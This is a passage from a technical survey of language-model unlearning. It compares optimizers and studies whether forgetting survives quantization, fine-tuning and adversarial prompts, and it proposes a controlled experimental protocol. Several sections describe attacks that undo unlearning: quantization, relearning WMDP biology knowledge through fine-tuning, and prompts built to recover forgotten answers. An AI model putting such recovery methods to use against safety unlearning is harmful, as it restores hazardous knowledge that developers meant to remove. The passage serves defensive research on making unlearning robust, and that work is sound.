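In their ablation, Huang and colleagues compared this schedule with training on the forgetting and retain losses together, using ten trials per method to forget a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. With the schedule, the average gap from the retrained model across three accuracy scores and a privacy score fell from 3.20 to 2.00 points, and the KL divergence from that model fell from 0.32 to 0.23. On TinyImageNet, the average gap fell from 6.62 to 5.83, but the KL divergence stayed at 0.73. The schedule changes the order and number of updates as well as their direction, so the ablation doesn't show that curvature alone caused the gain. Alternating retain steps may also recover part of K-FADE's advantage without a curvature estimate, which is a reason to include them among its first-order baselines.

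## Testing whether the forgetting survives changes to the weights

The comparisons so far tested each model with the weights that unlearning produced, but those weights often change later. Developers quantize models, storing the weights in fewer bits to save memory, and they or their customers may fine-tune the model on new data. Either change can bring back text that the model seemed to have forgotten. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes quantization as one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it needs no special prompts, no further training on the forget set and no access to the training pipeline. Forgotten text can also return when someone quantizes a model only to save memory.

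### How rounding can undo an update

Simple quantization divides the range of the weights into equal intervals and stores only which interval each weight falls in. With $N$ bits, *QUAIL* (2026) gives the width of an interval as

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}.$$

Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.08 to 0.08. The intervals are 0.01 wide at 4 bits and 0.000625 wide at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0234 to 0.0242, both values fall between 0.02 and 0.03, so the 4-bit model stores the same number before and after unlearning, while the 8-bit model stores different numbers.

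If weights are spread evenly within intervals of width $\Delta$, a weight that moves by $\delta$ has a $\delta/\Delta$ chance of crossing a 4-bit boundary. In the earlier 2,000-step example, a weight typically moves by 0.0002 under AdamW and 0.0008 under fully clipped Sophia, so the chances are 2% and 8%. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) similarly argues that the learning rates common on MUSE and TOFU, about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$, change the weights too little for 4-bit storage to keep the change, though 8-bit storage often can. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), raising the learning rate showed promise for preventing recovery.

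The forgetting could still survive, because the 8% of weights that cross a boundary each jump by 0.01, which keeps the average change at 0.0008. Only a test can show whether such a coarse version of the update still suppresses the text.

### Sophia, Adam and sign-based steps on MUSE

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on SOUL, ran this test with different optimizers in *Downgrade to Upgrade*. They rank optimizers by "grade", meaning how much information about the loss each one uses. Sophia ranks above Adam, and Adam ranks above versions that compress its steps. 8-bit Adam compresses them mildly, while 1-bit Adam, also called signAdam, keeps only the sign of the averaged gradient, so every weight moves by the full learning rate.

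Lang and colleagues unlearned the two MUSE corpora with NPO under each of the four optimizers, then quantized the models to 4 bits with GPTQ, a widely used method. They describe the optimizers as comparable before quantization. Afterwards, the model trained with Sophia recalled the most forget-set material, followed by the one trained with Adam. The models trained with the compressed versions of the optimizers kept more of their forgetting. The scores for Sophia appear only in a chart.

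Before quantization, a 1-bit step did about as well as Sophia's, even though it contains no curvature information. This suggests that curvature adds little on this loss, but the test provides little evidence about GradDiff, where Sophia's reported gain was largest.

The appendix gives numbers for the first-order optimizers. The table below shows each NPO run's scores before and after quantization. SignSGD takes the sign of the current gradient instead of the average.

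| Optimizer | Verbatim recall, news | Retain score, news | Verbatim recall, books | Retain score, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 to 34.2 | 55.2 to 48.2 | 99.8 to 85.3 | 66.9 to 50.5 |
| Adam | 0.9 to 34.0 | 43.4 to 47.0 | 0 to 48.5 | 53.7 to 51.0 |
| signSGD | 2.7 to 29.4 | 37.4 to 46.0 | 0 to 15.6 | 44.5 to 42.0 |
| 1-bit Adam | 0.7 to 14.4 | 42.3 to 41.4 | 0 to 30.7 | 35.9 to 52.5 |

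(The appendix labels the second retain score only as "with attack". It most likely means quantization, because the drop for the original model matches what the paper says quantization did.)

On the news articles, quantization almost completely reversed the unlearning done with Adam. The unlearned model's verbatim recall rose to 34.0, compared with 34.2 for the original model quantized the same way. One would expect this if most weights rounded to the same values in both models.

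The claim that the optimizers were comparable before quantization holds better for the news articles than for the books. On the news articles, 1-bit Adam was within about a point of Adam on both verbatim recall and the retain score. On the books, its retain score was 18 points lower, so its greater robustness came with more damage. Quantization then raised 1-bit Adam's retain score on the books from 35.9 to 52.5, which suggests that rounding reversed some of the damage along with some of the forgetting.

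### Flatter regions or longer distances

Lang and colleagues argue that a compressed optimizer acts as a "denoiser" because it maps slightly different values to the same bits. In a related explanation, they argue that noisier optimizers settle in regions of the loss where small changes to the weights have less effect.

The first explanation is incomplete because the compression applies to the update during training, whereas quantization changes the finished weights. Taking the sign of each step doesn't make the final weights any more likely to survive rounding.

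Their own experiment weakens the second explanation for the sign-based methods. They took pairs of unlearned models and tested the weights along the straight line between them,

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If the scores stay stable along the whole line, the two models probably lie in the same low region, or basin, of the loss. The scores did stay stable between Adam and both sign-based optimizers, so these optimizers probably reached the same basin as Adam. A different basin therefore probably doesn't explain why they were more robust, although they may have reached a flatter part of the same one.

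The optimizers may instead have moved the weights by different distances. Lang and colleagues don't report these distances, but their settings give some indication of them. They searched learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ for both Adam and its compressed versions. At the same rate, a noisy weight moves about 4.4 times as far per step under 1-bit Adam as under Adam, the same ratio as for clipped Sophia. Even if 1-bit Adam used the lowest rate and Adam the highest, 1-bit Adam's steps on noisy weights would be about 2.2 times as long.

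If the net distance a weight moves determines robustness, 1-bit Adam should keep more of its forgetting than signSGD. The signs of averaged gradients tend to agree from one step to the next, so at equal learning rates a noisy weight ends up about 3.6 times as far from its start under 1-bit Adam as under Adam. The signs of separate noisy gradients are independent, so signSGD moves the weight about the same net distance as Adam. In three of four cases, 1-bit Adam did keep more of its forgetting. Verbatim recall after quantization was 14.4 with 1-bit Adam against 29.4 with signSGD for NPO on the news articles, 11.8 against 27.2 for GradDiff on the news articles, and 23.9 against 36.5 for GradDiff on the books. For NPO on the books, recall was higher with 1-bit Adam, at 30.7 against 15.6.

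Sophia was the least robust of the four, which is harder to explain. If it had clipped nearly every weight, its steps would have been the same as those of 1-bit Adam at the same learning rate and averaging constant, and it should have been about as robust. Its steps must therefore have differed, perhaps because it used a lower learning rate or because the floor or the curvature estimate shortened many of them. The appendix doesn't give Sophia's learning rate, $\gamma$, $\varepsilon$ or curvature estimator. Logging the share of weights clipped and how far each model moved would settle much of this. If the Sophia model moved the least, distance could account for its result, but if it moved as far as the 1-bit model, something else about its steps made the forgetting fragile.

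Other work gives the distance explanation some support. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Siddiqui and colleagues that unlearning algorithms resist relearning better when they end further from the original weights. The paper's method, REPO, moved the weights further than NPO and was more robust to relearning. Both results are correlations between methods that also differ in other ways.

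Total distance also doesn't capture where the change happens. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a robust update should concentrate on weights that matter for the forget set and avoid those that matter for the retain set. Optimizers can differ in how they distribute their changes. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), which studies ordinary training, Muon's updates had a larger total length than AdamW's but a smaller effect in the most affected direction, with each optimizer at its best learning rate.

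The flat-region explanation also has some theoretical support. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much unlearning can delay relearning by gradient descent. The limit depends on the forget loss at the unlearned weights and on the ratio of that loss's largest to smallest curvature there. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which language models don't have, and an upper limit gives only the longest possible delay.

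### Optimizers that use only loss values

Lang and colleagues also tested an optimizer that never computes a gradient. A zeroth-order method nudges all the weights in a random direction $u_i$, measures the loss on both sides, and estimates the gradient from the difference:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(\theta+\mu u_i) - f(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i.$$

This amounts to minimizing a smoothed loss, the average of $f$ over small random changes to the weights. For $d$ weights and directions of length 1, a second-order expansion gives

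$$f_\mu(\theta) \approx f(\theta) + \frac{\mu^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. The smoothed loss therefore penalizes high curvature, and this is the reason Lang and colleagues expect its solutions to tolerate changes to the weights.

That reason is doubtful for quantization because the smoothing covers such small changes to the weights. Lang and colleagues don't report $\mu$, but if it were 0.001, each random change would have a total length of 0.001, whereas rounding 7 billion weights to intervals of 0.01 changes them by a total length of about 240. We can infer little about the loss that far away from a penalty on curvature so close to the solution. The noise in the gradient estimate probably matters more, since it moves the weights at random throughout the run.

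The hybrid optimizer alternates between blocks of Adam steps and equally long blocks of zeroth-order steps, ending with a zeroth-order block. The next table shows the NPO results before and after quantization.

| Optimizer and corpus | Verbatim recall | Forget-set questions | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order, news | 21.3 to 17.3 | 39.2 to 26.3 | 41.2 to 29.0 |
| Hybrid, news | 8.9 to 8.4 | 35.9 to 32.0 | 38.9 to 34.0 |
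| Zeroth-order, books | 20.7 to 16.2 | 23.9 to 16.4 | 36.6 to 21.1 |
| Hybrid, books | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 54.8 to 38.5 |

The forgotten text did not return after quantization with either optimizer. But the zeroth-order models lost a great deal of retain knowledge when quantized, ending at 21.1 on the books compared with 50.5 for the quantized original, so part of their apparent robustness is general damage. The hybrid did much better on the books, where forgetting stayed complete and the retain score fell by about as much as the original model's. For GradDiff on the news articles, however, quantization raised the hybrid model's verbatim recall from 9.2 to 19.0, above the 11.8 of 1-bit Adam.

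The zeroth-order method's higher recall before quantization can be the better result by MUSE's standard, although Lang and colleagues treat it as weaker unlearning. On the news articles, the zeroth-order model scores 21.3 on verbatim recall, close to a retrained model's 20.8, while Adam's 0.9 is far too low.

To test relearning on WMDP, Lang and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on 40 forget-set examples for a varying number of epochs and measured how much biology accuracy it regained. According to their charts, the zeroth-order model forgot less at first but regained less than the Adam model, and after many epochs it resisted relearning better than the hybrid. General ability fell in some runs. The average score on three general tests was 53.3 for the original model and, after unlearning with RMU, 53.4 with Adam, 48.9 with the hybrid and 41.5 with the zeroth-order method.

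The distance the weights moved could explain these results as well. For NPO on WMDP, the first-order runs took 150 steps at learning rates of up to $10^{-5}$, while the zeroth-order and hybrid runs took up to 400 steps at rates between $10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$. Lang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best utility, so some of the selected models may have taken only 100 steps. Even so, the zeroth-order and hybrid runs could have moved the weights farther, and without measured distances we can't separate the effect of that movement from the effect of the gradient estimate.

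### Adversarial prompts and later fine-tuning

Jia and colleagues tested a change to the input instead of the weights. They added prompts designed to bring back forgotten answers, for example by first showing the model a question and answer from the retain set. The table gives forget accuracy on TOFU.

| Loss and optimizer | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, AdamW | 72.25% | 72.25% |
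| GradDiff, Sophia | 10.25% | 16.00% |
| PO, AdamW | 37.00% | 37.00% |
| PO, Sophia | 28.75% | 31.25% |
| NPO, AdamW | 16.00% | 25.00% |
| NPO, Sophia | 16.00% | 20.00% |

(The first figure is 72.75% in the paper's main table.) Jia and colleagues conclude that SOUL is more robust because accuracy stayed lower under Sophia for every loss. For GradDiff and PO, though, accuracy under Sophia was already lower without the prompt, and the prompt raised accuracy only in the Sophia runs. GradDiff's rise to 16.00% may not reflect recovered knowledge. If guessing scores about 16.7%, the prompt only raised accuracy from below chance to about chance level.

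NPO allows the fairest comparison because both runs started at 16.00% accuracy. The prompt raised accuracy by 9 points under AdamW and by 4 under Sophia. The 5-point gap is 20 questions out of 400, which is less than two standard errors if the questions are independent. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test robustness comprehensively.

McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B models that had been unlearned with K-FADE, RMU and ELM. They trained each model for 200 steps with AdamW, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 8. Fine-tuning restored nearly all the WMDP biology accuracy. Ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to restore it in the RMU and ELM models. The K-FADE model regained the least accuracy when trained on that text, but it too regained it after training on biology papers related to the forget set.

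K-FADE's partial resistance is consistent with its method, which changes the weights mainly along directions that have little effect on retain outputs. Its retain sample for the biology steps came from Wikitext, so further training on similar text produces only weak gradients along those directions and reverses the change slowly. Text close to the forget set produces much stronger gradients along them.

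These findings are compatible with Sophia doing well under adversarial prompts and badly under quantization. A prompt does not change the weights, so even an update too small to survive quantization's rounding can withstand it. Rounding changes every weight slightly, regardless of what the model has forgotten, whereas fine-tuning on related text moves the weights towards restoring the forgotten material. The experiments also used different models, losses and data, so a good result in one does not predict a good result in another.

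McKinney and colleagues found a partial repair for developers who still control the weights. They store the difference between the unlearned and original weights and add it to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

Reapplying the stored update lowered WMDP biology accuracy again, even after the model had been trained on part of the forget set, and K-FADE's update worked better than those of RMU and ELM. The repair takes almost no computation. It suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but it can't protect a model whose weights are public. The chart shows only biology accuracy, so it is unclear how much the second application harms other abilities. If the fine-tuned model started from the unlearned weights, the formula applies the same update twice, so developers should measure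 retain performance again before using the result.

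## Designing a comparison that separates curvature from step size

Some unlearning methods control the length of each step without using curvature to rescale individual weights. If they can match the gains reported for Sophia, curvature isn't needed to explain those gains. These methods are also candidate baselines for a fairer test.

### Normalized gradients and an automatic learning rate

NGDiff, a method from Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, scales the forget and retain gradients to the same length before combining them. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the ordinary training loss on the two sets, the update is

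$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta d, \qquad d = \frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} - \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}.$$

The direction is the same as GradDiff's when $\lambda$ is reset to $\|g_f\|/\|g_r\|$ at every step. The length of $d$ is at most 2, however large the gradients become. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients, a small step lowers the retain loss by about $\eta\|g_r\|(1-\cos\varphi)$ and raises the forget loss by about $\eta\|g_f\|(1-\cos\varphi)$.

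For example, take $g_f = (10, 0)$ and $g_r = (0.3, 0.4)$. GradDiff with $\lambda = 1$ combines the gradients into $(-9.7, 0.4)$, and its step raises the retain loss by $2.75\eta$. NGDiff has $d = (-0.4, 0.8)$, and its step lowers the retain loss by $0.2\eta$ and still raises the forget loss by $4\eta$.

NGDiff also sets its own learning rate, and this part does use curvature. The rate minimizes a quadratic approximation of the retain loss along $d$:

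$$\eta^* = \frac{g_r^\top d}{d^\top H_r d}.$$

Every ten steps, NGDiff measures the retain loss at the current weights, one step forward and one step back, and fits a parabola to the three values. If they are 0.100, 0.094 and 0.110, the minimum is two steps ahead, so the learning rate doubles. The retain-loss Hessian $H_r$ enters only through the number $d^\top H_r d$, where $d$ is the update direction, and this number changes the length of the step but not its direction. NGDiff therefore shows that curvature can help an optimizer by improving its step size alone.

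Bu and colleagues list Adam as the optimizer for their unlearning runs. Adam cancels any scaling that applies to the whole gradient, so normalization probably mattered in these runs mainly by changing the balance between forgetting and retention. The guarantees above cover plain steps along $d$, and Adam's rescaling can break them. Anyone using Adam should therefore measure the retain loss along the step Adam actually takes.

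The table gives verbatim recall of the forget set first and the retain score second. GradDiff here weights the two sets equally.

| Benchmark and model | Original | GradDiff | NPO | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.31 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.75 |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.01, 0.32 | 0.71, 0.68 | 0.00, 0.72 |
| TOFU, Mistral-7B | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.39, 0.34 | 0.01, 1.00 |
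| MUSE news, Llama-2-7B | 0.56, 0.65 | 0.04, 0.28 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.56 |
| MUSE news, Mistral-7B | 0.58, 0.41 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.11, 0.32 | 0.10, 0.35 |
| MUSE news, Phi-1.5 | 0.02, 0.37 | 0.01, 0.06 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

NGDiff has the best balance in the first five rows. In the last row it destroyed the model's retain knowledge, as it did with Falcon-1B on MUSE, where the score fell from 0.39 to 0.03. But Bu and colleagues write that NGDiff still performs well on these small models. The NPO baseline is weak because its loss, as printed, has no retain term.

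An ablation on Phi-1.5 separates normalization from the automatic rate. With manually tuned fixed rates, GradDiff had a retain score of 0.31 and NGDiff had 0.61, with almost the same recall. The automatic rate raised NGDiff's score to 0.75, so about two thirds of NGDiff's total improvement over fixed-rate GradDiff came without curvature information. The automatic rate lowered GradDiff's retain score from 0.31 to 0.03. Bu and colleagues did not test Sophia, so their results can't show which approach is better.

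### The weight NPO puts on each example

NPO limits the forgetting through the loss itself. For one example, with $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta) = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x).$$

The last factor is the gradient of GA, so NPO is GA with each example weighted by $w = 2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r = 1$ and $w = 1$. Once the log-probability of the answer has fallen by $u$, the weight is $w = 2/(1+e^{\beta u})$. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ and a 40-token answer. Its middle column gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities as a fraction of its starting value.

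| Fall in log-probability, $u$ | Probability per token | NPO weight | GA weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 78% | 0.54 | 1 |
| 20 | 61% | 0.24 | 1 |
| 40 | 37% | 0.036 | 1 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.00009 | 1 |

AdamW and clipped Sophia both rescale the gradient, so a smaller $w$ doesn't shorten their steps in proportion. But it does give the retain gradient more weight relative to the forget gradient. At $w = 0.036$, that relative weight is 28 times what it would be under GradDiff with the same $\lambda$. As the answers become unlikely, the run gradually turns into ordinary training on the retain set.

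This may be why Sophia added less to NPO than to GradDiff in SOUL's TOFU experiment. GradDiff's forget term keeps changing the model for as long as the run lasts, so an optimizer that takes longer steps can produce a very different model. The effect of NPO's forget term fades once the answers are unlikely, so two optimizers with different step lengths can produce similar models.

The explanation is untested, and the pattern is also uncertain. Both of SOUL's NPO runs scored near chance, which could hide a difference between them. Choi and colleagues found that Sophia led AdamW by an average of 0.06 with GradDiff and 0.05 with NPO.

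One test would be to vary $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $w$ approaches 1 for every example and NPO becomes GA, so Sophia's lead should grow if the explanation is right. The test requires the log-probability of the whole answer. Averaging over the tokens of a 40-token answer would turn a fall of 100 into a fall of 2.5, which leaves $w$ at 0.88 when $\beta = 0.1$.

### Learning rates can reverse a ranking

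Small changes in the learning rate can make a method look useless or destructive. When Bu and colleagues ran NGDiff on Phi-1.5 with a fixed rate of $10^{-5}$, the model did not forget. At $10^{-4}$, its retain score fell from 100% to about 50%. When the rate was set automatically, it rose from $5\times10^{-5}$ to about $2\times10^{-4}$ during the run, so a rate that does damage at the start may be safe later.

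*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that changing the learning rate reversed the ranking of RMU and KL minimization on models that process both images and text. RMU won clearly at $10^{-5}$, where KL minimization seemed to have no effect, but KL minimization won by a wide margin at $5\times10^{-5}$. In experiments on code models, *Scrub It Out!* (2025) found that the learning rate affected utility much more than the loss weights did. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that a configuration tuned on one model or dataset frequently fails on another, which is a reason to distrust baselines run with another paper's defaults.

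The learning rates that Choi and colleagues selected cast some doubt on Sophia's largest leads. Sophia led by at least 0.10 in two NPO runs on TOFU's 5% split, where its rate was $2\times10^{-5}$ and AdamW's was $10^{-5}$. On the 10% split, AdamW's rate was $3\times10^{-5}$ on the smaller model and $2\times10^{-5}$ on the larger, and the optimizers finished within 0.01 of each other. Runs on the 5% split have half as many steps, so one would expect AdamW to need a higher rate there, especially since it stopped short of the retrained model's loss. It is unclear why they selected a lower one. Choi and colleagues describe a grid of nine rates, but their selected values include $7\times10^{-6}$ and $1.5\times10^{-5}$, which are not on it, so some optimizers may have had a finer search than others.

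How an optimizer stores its running averages also matters. For this reason, *DualOptim* (Zhong, Luo and Liu, 2025) keeps separate averages for the forget and retain gradients. Its follow-up, *DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that separate averages brought only marginal gains on language models, and instead combines one shared average with a correction for each objective. A comparison should therefore handle the two gradients the same way for every optimizer.

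### Muon and SOAP

Choi and colleagues also tested three optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a unit. Muon takes the averaged gradient $M = U\Sigma V^\top$ and sets all its singular values to 1, so it steps along $UV^\top$. It avoids computing the decomposition by rescaling $M$ and repeating

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac32 X - \tfrac12 XX^\top X,$$

which takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 in three rounds. This is the matrix counterpart of taking signs, and it needs no curvature estimate.

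KL-Shampoo keeps running averages $L$ of $GG^\top$ and $R$ of $G^\top G$, where $G$ now stands for a layer's gradient matrix, and steps along $L^{-1/4}GR^{-1/4}$. SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of two such averages. Like K-FAC, both optimizers store two matrices per layer, but they build them from gradients of the unlearning loss. These matrices, like AdamW's average of squared gradients, don't measure retain-set curvature.

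The next table averages the published overall scores across the two models and the 5% and 10% splits of TOFU.

| Loss | AdamW | Sophia | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| RMU | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Muon did about as well as Sophia without estimating curvature. SOAP beat AdamW in eleven of the twelve cases and tied in the other. On WMDP, where Choi and colleagues compared only AdamW and SOAP, GradDiff lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.8% to 45.3% with AdamW and to 50.8% with SOAP, and the model also forgot slightly more with SOAP. Like the K-FADE ablation, these results suggest that interactions between weights matter. They don't show that curvature matters, because a matrix of gradient products can capture interactions without measuring curvature.

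### A proposed protocol

The protocol proposed below is meant to separate the two explanations. Its six arms share the loss, the batches, the number of steps, the learning-rate schedule and the trainable weights. TOFU is a good first benchmark because its retrained reference model takes little compute to produce. The losses tested should include GradDiff and NPO.

| Arm | Step, before multiplying by the learning rate | Closest published run |
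|---|---|---|
| Tuned AdamW | $\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon)$ | Choi and colleagues, three seeds |
| Sign momentum | $\mathrm{sign}(m)$ | Lang and colleagues, NPO on MUSE |
| Sophia | $\mathrm{clip}(m/\max\{\gamma h, \varepsilon\}, 1)$ | Choi and colleagues, three seeds |
| Constant Sophia | The same, with one number $c$ in place of $h$ | Liu and colleagues, in pretraining |
| Shuffled Sophia | The same, with the entries of $h$ permuted | None of these studies |
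| K-FAC | $(G+\kappa I)^{-1}m$, with $G$ the retain-set estimate | McKinney and colleagues, one step |

The published runs that cover an arm of this comparison still leave gaps. Choi and colleagues tuned the learning rate but fixed both loss weights at 1, and they compared final scores rather than scores at equal KL. Lang and colleagues ran Sophia and sign momentum side by side only with NPO. The K-FADE ablation compared estimates at equal KL, but only over a single step. Liu and colleagues ran a clipping-only version, which is equivalent to constant Sophia, but in pretraining rather than unlearning.

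To see how the arms differ, suppose weight A has $m = 0.02$ and $h = 1$, weight B has $m = 0.0002$ and $h = 0.01$, and $\gamma$ is 0.04 with a negligible floor. Steps are in units of the learning rate.

| Arm | Step for A | Step for B |
|---|---|---|
| Sign momentum | 1 | 1 |
| Sophia | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Constant Sophia, $c = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled Sophia | 1 | 0.005 |

The average of $h$ is a poor choice for $c$, because a few large entries dominate it. If 999 weights have $h = 0.001$ and one has $h = 10$, the average is 11 times the typical value. A better choice is the value that clips the same share of weight updates in each layer as Sophia does.

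For the shuffled arm, the experimenter should draw one permutation per weight matrix and keep it for the whole run. With a new permutation at every step, each weight's limits would average out over time and the arm would come to resemble constant Sophia. The permutation should leave out weights with $h = 0$, such as embedding rows for tokens that never appear. Otherwise some active weights would receive those zeros, and Sophia would clip their updates.

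The main Sophia arm should estimate curvature from retain examples with labels sampled from the model. SOUL's squared gradient can be an extra arm, since it is a noisy estimate and its failure wouldn't show that curvature is useless. A short pilot run can set $\gamma$ so that curvature determines the step for 30% to 50% of the weights, with $\varepsilon$ at $10^{-12}$ so that the floor on the denominator has little effect.

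The K-FAC arm can fit its matrices once on the retain set and apply the damped inverse to the averaged gradient at every step. This keeps the number of steps equal across arms, whereas K-FADE takes a few large steps. A pilot should also set $\kappa$.

### Search budget and seeds

Each arm gets eight learning rates and four values of $\lambda$, or 32 runs per loss. Each arm needs its own range of rates, as in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), where each method's range runs from barely changing the model to reaching the target level of forgetting. Here the top rate should be higher, enough to clearly damage the retain set, so that the best setting doesn't sit at the edge of the search.

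The six most promising settings in each arm then get five seeds each, which adds 30 runs per arm. The total for six arms is 372 runs per loss, or 62 hours on one GPU if a run takes ten minutes. If that is too much, *Learning What to Forget* (2026) describes a routine that takes less compute: it tunes the loss settings first, then retunes only the learning rate in each new evaluation setting. Either way, the experimenter should choose settings on one half of the test questions and report scores on the other half.

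A comparison with five seeds per arm can detect only fairly large differences. The main score could be the largest gap between the truth-ratio distributions of the unlearned and retrained models, where zero is ideal. If this gap has a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of about 0.019, so differences below about 0.04 are hard to distinguish from noise. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 18 seeds per arm. Using the same seeds and batch order in every arm can reduce this noise.

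### Comparing at equal KL or equal distance

The comparison should plot each arm as a curve of the gap against the retain-set KL from the original model. Suppose AdamW has a gap of 0.30 at a KL of 0.02 and 0.10 at a KL of 0.04, while Sophia has a gap of 0.15 at a KL of 0.03. Interpolating between the two AdamW runs gives a gap of 0.20 at Sophia's KL, so Sophia leads by 0.05. Comparing Sophia with only the first AdamW run would give a lead of 0.15, three times as large.

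The gap grows again when a run forgets too much, so it should be reported with a plot of forget-set ROUGE. The KL should be measured on retain text that was not used for training or for estimating curvature.

Comparing optimizers at equal distance is a useful second test, particularly for models that will later be quantized. But it puts curvature methods at a disadvantage, as the two-weight example showed. Sophia could do worse at equal distance and still cause less damage for the same amount of forgetting.

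### What each outcome would mean

Two arms match if the confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within a margin set in advance, such as 0.05. A non-significant difference is not enough, since a small experiment can miss a real difference between the optimizers.

| Result at equal retain-set KL | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| AdamW matches Sophia | The published lead came from tuning or from how far each run went |
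| Constant and shuffled Sophia match Sophia, and all three beat AdamW | Step-size control explains the gain |
| The same, but sign momentum falls short | The gain also needs shorter steps where averaged gradients are small, but not curvature |
| Constant and shuffled Sophia both fall short of Sophia | The curvature estimate contributes |
| Constant Sophia matches, shuffled Sophia falls short | Misplaced curvature does harm, but correct curvature adds nothing |
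| Shuffled Sophia matches, constant Sophia falls short | Varied step limits help, whichever weights receive them |
| K-FAC beats Sophia, which only matches constant Sophia | Curvature probably helps through interactions that a diagonal estimate misses |

### How the controls can mislead

The main danger is that clipping makes the arms nearly identical. If Sophia and shuffled Sophia each clip 98% of the weights, their steps can differ on at most 4% of them. On each weight, the two steps have the same sign and differ by at most the learning rate, so the difference between the full steps is at most about 20% as long as either step. Matching results would then show that curvature did not matter at those settings, but not that it can't help. The pilot therefore sets $\gamma$ first. A separate run with SOUL's published settings should log the clipped share.

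Constant Sophia becomes sign momentum if $c$ is too small. If $c$ is too large, it becomes gradient descent with momentum, where weights with large gradients dominate. If constant Sophia does worse than Sophia, that counts as evidence for curvature only if the gap persists when $c$ is a few times larger or smaller.

Shuffled Sophia can do worse than ordinary Sophia because it assigns harmful step limits, for example by allowing full steps on the weights that matter most for the retain set. This makes it a weaker control than constant Sophia. Shuffling within each matrix also preserves differences between layers, so even if shuffled Sophia performs as well as ordinary Sophia, knowing which layers have high curvature may still help. A second version that shuffles across the whole model would test for that benefit.

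Sophia could also beat both controls without benefiting from curvature, because if $h$ is an average of squared gradients, it partly measures gradient size, which AdamW also uses. The curvature explanation would be stronger if the sampled-label estimate also beat the squared gradient at equal KL.

Sign momentum always takes full-size steps, so weights with noisy gradients keep moving back and forth until the learning rate falls. AdamW has a different disadvantage in short runs because its usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999 averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps. That is longer than a typical TOFU run with batches of 32, so large early gradients continue to shorten later steps. Setting $\beta_2$ to 0.95, the value SOUL uses for Sophia, would remove this disadvantage.

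K-FAC can do worse in the comparison because of poor damping or because its matrices are out of date by the end of the run. It can also have an unfair advantage, because it limits the same retain-set KL that the comparison holds equal. Measuring the KL on unrelated instructions, as McKinney and colleagues did with Alpaca, would show whether the advantage extends beyond text like the retain set.
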